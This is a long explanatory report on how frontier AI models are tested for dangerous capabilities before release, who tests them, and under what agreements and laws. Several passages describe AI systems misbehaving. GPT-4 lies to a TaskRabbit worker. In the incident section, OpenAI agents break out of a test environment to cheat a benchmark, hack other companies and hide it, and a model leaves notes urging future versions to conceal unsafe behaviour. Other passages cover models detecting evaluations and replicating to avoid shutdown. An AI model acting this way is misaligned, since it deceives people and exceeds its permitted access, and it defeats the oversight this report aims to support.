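# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities before release, and responding when a rival developer makes a leap

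## Dangerous capabilities, pre-release tests and the race between developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models usually test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as giving a novice workable help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Company staff run many of the tests, and third-party evaluators (private or governmental organisations that did not develop the model) run others. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards such as refusals, usage monitoring and access limits reduce the harm a capable model can do.

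Several companies are building frontier AI models at once. When one moves ahead, the others have a reason to hurry, and one way to do that is to cut testing short.

### From training to release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that one model handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and scientific questions. Governments and companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul used much the same definition, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The definition is relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier when a competitor builds a better one.

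The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development as overlapping stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Engineers then connect it to tools, filters and an interface. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test before the final model is ready.

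Deployment takes two forms. In *internal deployment*, the company's own staff use the model, often before anyone else can. In public release, customers use it through an app or a programming interface, or download its weights, the learned numerical values that make up the model. Months can pass between the end of training and release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and became available to the public in March 2023. A test just before release may therefore come late. By then the model may have been doing real work inside the company for some time, and its weights will have been at risk of theft.

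### Four kinds of harm

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three dangers that the policies cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some companies also test for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is largely that a model could supply expertise. Much of the written knowledge is already online, but laboratory work fails in ways that written instructions do not cover. If someone with an undergraduate's training keeps failing at a step, and a model works out the mistake from their description, the model has supplied experience that person lacked. Evaluators use the term *uplift* for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Bengio and colleagues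 cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Some experts reply that the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of the procedures, still stop most novices. If they are right, a high troubleshooting score overstates the uplift.

A model might carry out a cyberattack on a hospital without a skilled person directing it, by finding a flaw in the hospital's software, writing code to exploit it and working its way through the network. Defenders need much of the same ability. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A list of those vulnerabilities could help both attackers and the people responsible for fixing them.

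*Loss of control* means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For example, a model might obtain money, rent a server and start a copy of itself there, so that switching off the original would no longer stop it. Evaluators at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and argued in *ARC Evals new report* that it might be hard to put any upper limit on the damage. Early models were poor at it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o completed some of the steps but did not succeed in any of 100 trials. Models have improved a great deal since. For loss of control to occur, a model would also have to tend to use the ability against its operators' wishes, and someone would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree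 widely about how likely this is.

Automated AI research does no direct damage, but it could leave testers less time to examine each new model. Thousands of copies of a model could work at once, each reading the results of last week's experiments, designing the next ones, and writing and running the code. Each new model would then arrive sooner. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set its threshold for this ability at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Of the four capabilities, this one bears most directly on competition, because a company that had it could use it to extend its lead.

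### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that describes levels of model ability, called *capability thresholds*, and the stronger precautions each one calls for. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI requires effective safeguards before releasing such a model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

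The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure in two steps. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, with risk thresholds, which would state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled. Risk thresholds are also harder to apply, because the risk depends on how many attackers there are, what else they could use and how well defenders respond, none of which can be learned by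 testing a model. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared use capability thresholds.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to new models without definitive evidence that the models had crossed one, because they could not rule it out.

A *system card* is a developer's report, usually published on release, of what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. It covers both the model and the usage rules, access controls and abuse monitoring around it. GPT-4's card describes two versions, an early one with few safety measures and the one OpenAI launched. The early version better shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

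### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and eventually used more than 50. It also gave early versions to ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC put the model in a simple program loop that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, then tested whether it could make money, replicate and avoid shutdown. ARC found it ineffective at these tasks. The test was limited, as OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, because ARC could not give the model extra training for the task and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. In one famous episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, to get a CAPTCHA solved, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The popular version leaves out how much people helped.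 According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone. The model did produce the false excuse, but the episode is poor evidence that it could devise such a plan alone.

Governments joined in from November 2023, when the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK founded an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States set up a counterpart. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the UK institute pre-release access by late April 2024. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America,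 Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, to define when a risk becomes intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that point. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The Seoul promises were voluntary, and the testing agreements and laws now in force are additional to them.

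### Why a competitor's progress matters

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the AI Security Institute estimate that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Full probing by experts, and studies of how much a model improves human volunteers' performance, can take several weeks more. The institute plans to reserve these longest tests for models that show a large jump in capability or a worrying result in earlier tests. This is awkward for a company trying to catch up, because a model good enough to answer a rival's leap is likely to need the longest testing.

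A developer that delays a release for more tests also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues note. Losing customers would leave it with less money for chips and researchers. Staff who want to work on the strongest models may also leave.

The loss of influence is the hardest to weigh. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Based on that reasoning, in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund accept that the underlying problem is real and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, but they still think dropping the commitment makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if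 they all act on it, none will pause.

The leading developer also faces a version of this problem. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would set off what it called "racing dynamics", lowering safety standards and speeding up development everywhere. Partly for this reason, it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launch. Expert forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without the further delay.

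### What counts as a leap

A *capability leap* is an advance by one developer well beyond the recent trend. People use the term for three different events, and the right response depends on which one happened.

A rival may have gained a capability in a model it has not released. In July 2025, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, which the public knew because OpenAI chose to announce it. Outsiders cannot test such a model and often have only announcements, leaks and rumours to go on. Customers cannot switch to it yet, and criminals cannot use it unless they steal the weights. The dangers come from inside the company, through weak security, careless internal use, or a research programme that the model is already speeding up.

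Once the rival releases the model, the commercial pressure becomes immediate. Evaluators and competitors can now examine it, and competitors can copy part of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Yet if the safeguards are good, a release can seriously hurt competitors' business while adding little danger for the public.

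A rival's release without comparable safeguards changes the *marginal risk* of everyone else's models, which is the risk each one adds given the risks that other available models already create. If anybody can get dangerous help from the rival's model, another company's refusals prevent less harm, and that company may be tempted to relax them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed for roughly this case. The problem is worst when the rival publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall them and users can remove safeguards more easily. This argument for relaxing safeguards applies only to the capability in question, so a rival's weak safeguards against cyberattacks are no reason to loosen protections against biological weapons. Somebody also has to establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is difficult from outside the company.

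A company that faces any of these events needs to know how evaluators find out what a new model can do and how those findings are used to decide whether to release it. It also needs to know whether there is an established protocol for responding when a rival leaps ahead.

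## Who tests frontier models before release, and under what agreements and laws

Outside evaluators test most frontier models because the developers let them. The US and UK governments get early access through voluntary agreements, and private evaluators arrange access with each developer. The European Union and California have binding rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. These rules mostly govern what a developer must assess and disclose, and few require it to give anyone else access to the model.

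### The main evaluators

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers predate the change. The table lists it with the other main evaluators.

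| Evaluator | What it tests | How it gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US government) | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons risks | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| National Security Agency, NSA (US government) | Advanced cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark | Voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order |
| AI Security Institute (UK government) | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control, and safeguards | Voluntary agreements with major developers |
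| METR (nonprofit) | Ability to work autonomously, including on AI research | Arrangement with each developer |
| Apollo Research (private) | Deception, sabotage and other signs of a model working against its operators | Arrangement with each developer |
| SecureBio (nonprofit) | Biological expertise, such as troubleshooting virology experiments | Arrangement with each developer |
| Irregular (security company) | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Arrangement with each developer |

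Government evaluators have an advantage over private ones because only people with security clearances can judge whether a model's answer comes dangerously close to secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio, for example, helped design the virology troubleshooting test on which o3 outscored most experts.

Private evaluators also have the weakest position. Companies can limit their access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one reason to please them, but it still relies on them for access to the models.

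### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and spoke of turning away from regulation, but the institute's work changed little.

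In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five companies as all the major US frontier developers, although Meta is not among them.

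NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST did not list the models or the findings, so the count shows that testing is routine but not how thorough it is.

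If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government. The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and the developer decides what to change.

CAISI is also small for its task. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

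In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre money and influence. Both could be right, but without published reports, outsiders have little chance of noticing if officials change findings before passing them up to the White House.

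### The executive order of June 2, 2026

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of danger. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 concerns cyberattacks. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
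2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

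The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Summaries often describe them as running up to the public release instead. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's window would open on August 2 at the earliest. Thirty days is enough for quick automated tests and some of the slower probing by experts.

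The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale likewise concludes that the government gets no veto and cannot require safety tests, and that developers keep control of when they release. But the disclaimer limits only what officials may set up under that section of the order, and does not remove powers the government already has under other laws.

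Under the classified benchmark, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so its biological testing would depend on CAISI and the developer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be submitting their models to an American intelligence agency.

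Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on it a few days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, and that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by September 10. A company that missed the briefing would therefore have had to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

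The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it without outside review. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for money, but they already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so the proposal would protect better against industry influence than against government error. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

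### Export controls as a way to stop a release

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models. The two are closely related. Anthropic meant Fable 5 for the general public and had blocked it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology.

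Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* traces the dispute to officials' worry that people could get around the models' safeguards. The department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the rest on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds, without quoting the letter, that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

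During the same weeks, OpenAI complied with a government request to release GPT-5.6 Sol at first only to partners that the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose the company's customers.

The US government has no general power to approve models, but it kept one company's newest models from the public for more than two weeks. Whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model is disputed, and a developer planning a release can't wait for a court to settle the question.

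### Who tests first, Washington or London

The UK institute routinely tested American models before release until September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The Financial Times called it the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic told the institute that only US organisations had the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the company had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations but still let the institute test it, so the restriction cannot be the whole explanation.

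Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request may be why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, though neither company has said so publicly.

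The UK institute still had some access. Its director told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This could have happened under a US-first policy if American testers finished in time. But if US agencies use most of the weeks before launch, the UK institute will not have time for its longest tests.

The administration reversed the request in October. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not list the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence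 of any outcome". The institute therefore has pre-release access again, but this still depends on voluntary agreements with companies and on American goodwill.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer may do this testing itself. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

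The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides for external testing. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model. A signatory may skip external evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe on that risk as one already assessed. It may also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer would find it hard to claim the first exception for a model far more capable than its predecessors. The second could matter more, because few organisations can test such a model well. OpenAI, Anthropic,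 Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act also gives the Commission powers that no US agency has by statute. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand the access needed for the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers date from August 2026. They are designed mainly for models on the European market, and do not require every developer to obtain a licence before launch.

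California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not itself require an outside test or audit, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no third party had examined the model.

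New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

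Federal law may override the state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Other members of Congress have drafted bills to give CAISI the permanent legal basis it lacks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they joined the programme and handed over the required information, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer that met both conditions could still release a model that had tested badly, unless Congress later added a licensing system. The bill will lapse if Congress has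 not passed it by early January 2027.

### If a developer declines a test

A developer can usually release a model even if it refuses testing by METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio. At least on paper, it can also refuse testing by CAISI and the NSA, because the June order sets no penalty for staying out. The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 include independent external audits, but they set no penalty for breaking that promise.

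Developers that refuse to take part can still face consequences. Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure on companies that stay out while their competitors take part, and WilmerHale expects parts of the scheme to be included in government contracts. A harsher consequence would be another letter from the Commerce Department. Developers know that the government has used export controls once, and this probably does more to keep them participating than anything in the order. The UK has much less leverage. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute's director could tell Parliament and the newspapers could report it, but only after the launch.

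Evaluators can also test a model after its public release, as CAISI does for some models. They would normally test it with its safeguards on, and their results would come too late to affect the first release or anything the company had already done with the model internally.

In Europe, the AI Office can fine a company that refuses testing. In California, a company that skips external testing breaks state law if its published framework commits it to such testing before every major release. If the framework mentions outside experts only "where appropriate", there is very little to enforce, which gives companies a legal reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

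## What evaluators may see and publish

A developer can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its new model even if they had only five days with a version that refused most of their questions. What evaluators can find depends on which version they receive, whether it still has its refusals and filters, how long they can use it, and which internal documents they can read. Whoever controls publication decides how much of the result the public learns.

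### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They are partly intended to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, sometimes with refusals and filters removed | Some internal values, and extra training on the evaluator's own data | All internal values, and full control over extra training |
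| Information | Lists of safeguards and brief statements about the company's own results | Test methods, sample sizes and measured performance of safety filters | Full internal reports, test transcripts and details of the training data |
| Errors it can catch | Mistaking a refusal for inability; missing obvious weaknesses | Underestimating rare or suppressed abilities | Missing behaviour that no prompt brings out |
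| Main security cost | Leaked prompts that get past safeguards | Clues to the model's size and design | Possible reconstruction of parts of the model |

At AL1, evaluators have *black-box* access, meaning they send the model prompts and read its answers. Those answers are more informative if the developer provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as developers often do for CAISI. If evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, it helps them tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

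Black-box testing can miss rare successes. If a model gives the right answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts, evaluators who ask it 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, while an attacker can keep asking. With *grey-box* access, at AL2, evaluators can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets them estimate the success rate directly for a short answer. They can also train the model further on their own examples, which may bring out an ability that ordinary prompts did not.

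*White-box* access, at AL3, lets evaluators inspect all of the model's internal calculations and alter them while it runs, to look for behaviour that prompts alone would not reveal. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access because models can detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only because it has detected the test could pass every black-box check.

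Wider access also gives an evaluator more to leak. A skilled person can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities available at AL2, and might recover some of its weights at AL3. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and having evaluators work through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the danger, although some of the privacy tools they discuss are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

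Many leaks would need no sophisticated attack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and sets out seven categories of risk, including stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that stays open after a test ends. Google supported the study, which was done at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its servers, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

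Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*. A developer that had the questions could train the model on them, even by accident, and the score would no longer measure the model's ability.

Even good access is of little use without time. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues suggest access level AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 for a step change. A company answering a rival's leap would therefore have to give its evaluators the deepest access and the most time for testing.

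### Why the final checkpoint is too late

Until recently, companies called in outside evaluators after post-training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Testing at that point can be early enough for dangers that begin with release, but not for dangers from internal deployment, because the company may already have been using the model for months. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was "not an adequate framework" for managing AI risk.

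In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents also hacked into other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

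The harm came from OpenAI's internal testing, which an evaluator examining only the customer product would not have covered. That evaluator might also have badly underestimated the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were over 100 times less prone to do this when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup.

TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outside observers working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. This is hard to verify. OpenAI's own staff were already there, so an outsider would have helped only by noticing something they missed and getting the company to act on it. The argument for giving outsiders earlier access is stronger than the argument that it would have prevented this incident.

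Evaluators can get earlier access to a model by testing checkpoints, which leaves more time to act on a bad result. OpenAI has let outsiders examine early checkpoints since GPT-4. But a checkpoint doesn't come with a record of how the company trained the model or what the model has been doing for staff. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone with access to the training records can find out whether the company trained it to do well on that test.

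Training records can also reveal problems that the finished model hides. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs routinely. These reviewers could examine sensitive material but publish only their conclusion, and apply what they learn about deceptive models across several developers.

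Evaluators could also test a model again at set points in its development and deployment. The AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model passes the previous best during training, after major changes to a deployed system, and when outside developments let people draw more capability from it. A competitor's new agent software could therefore be a reason to retest an unchanged model. METR has tried assessing companies on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models within the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

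### Two embedded programmes

An *embedded evaluator* works continuously inside a company, with access that at best comes close to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access on September 12, 2026, in an essay that also proposed slowing capability gains. Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" for OpenAI the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

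Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

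Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives most of the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), quotes many of the terms of these agreements. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four.

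| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six from Apollo; no reported figures for the others |
| Scope | The company's risk levels, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each of the four organisations |
| Duration | No reported end date | Four months for Apollo; none reported for the others |
| Funding | METR's own | METR takes no money from AI companies; no reported terms for the others |
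| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For Apollo, anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | For Apollo, employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
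| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may dispute redactions publicly | Apollo will publish two reports and may explain how redactions affect them |

Anthropic's arrangement comes close to the September pledge. The METR team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It does not see customer data or lawyers' advice, but many ordinary employees would not either. The lack of details about model architecture is a more serious gap. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

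So far only METR has these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those at the bottom and can publish without permission. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work, but the right still gives the company editorial control over what they publish.

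OpenAI's first phase falls well short of employee-like access. Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it learns. This work is useful, but an employee who noticed a problem outside these areas could pursue it more freely.

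Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee with the most worrying information may well be someone OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

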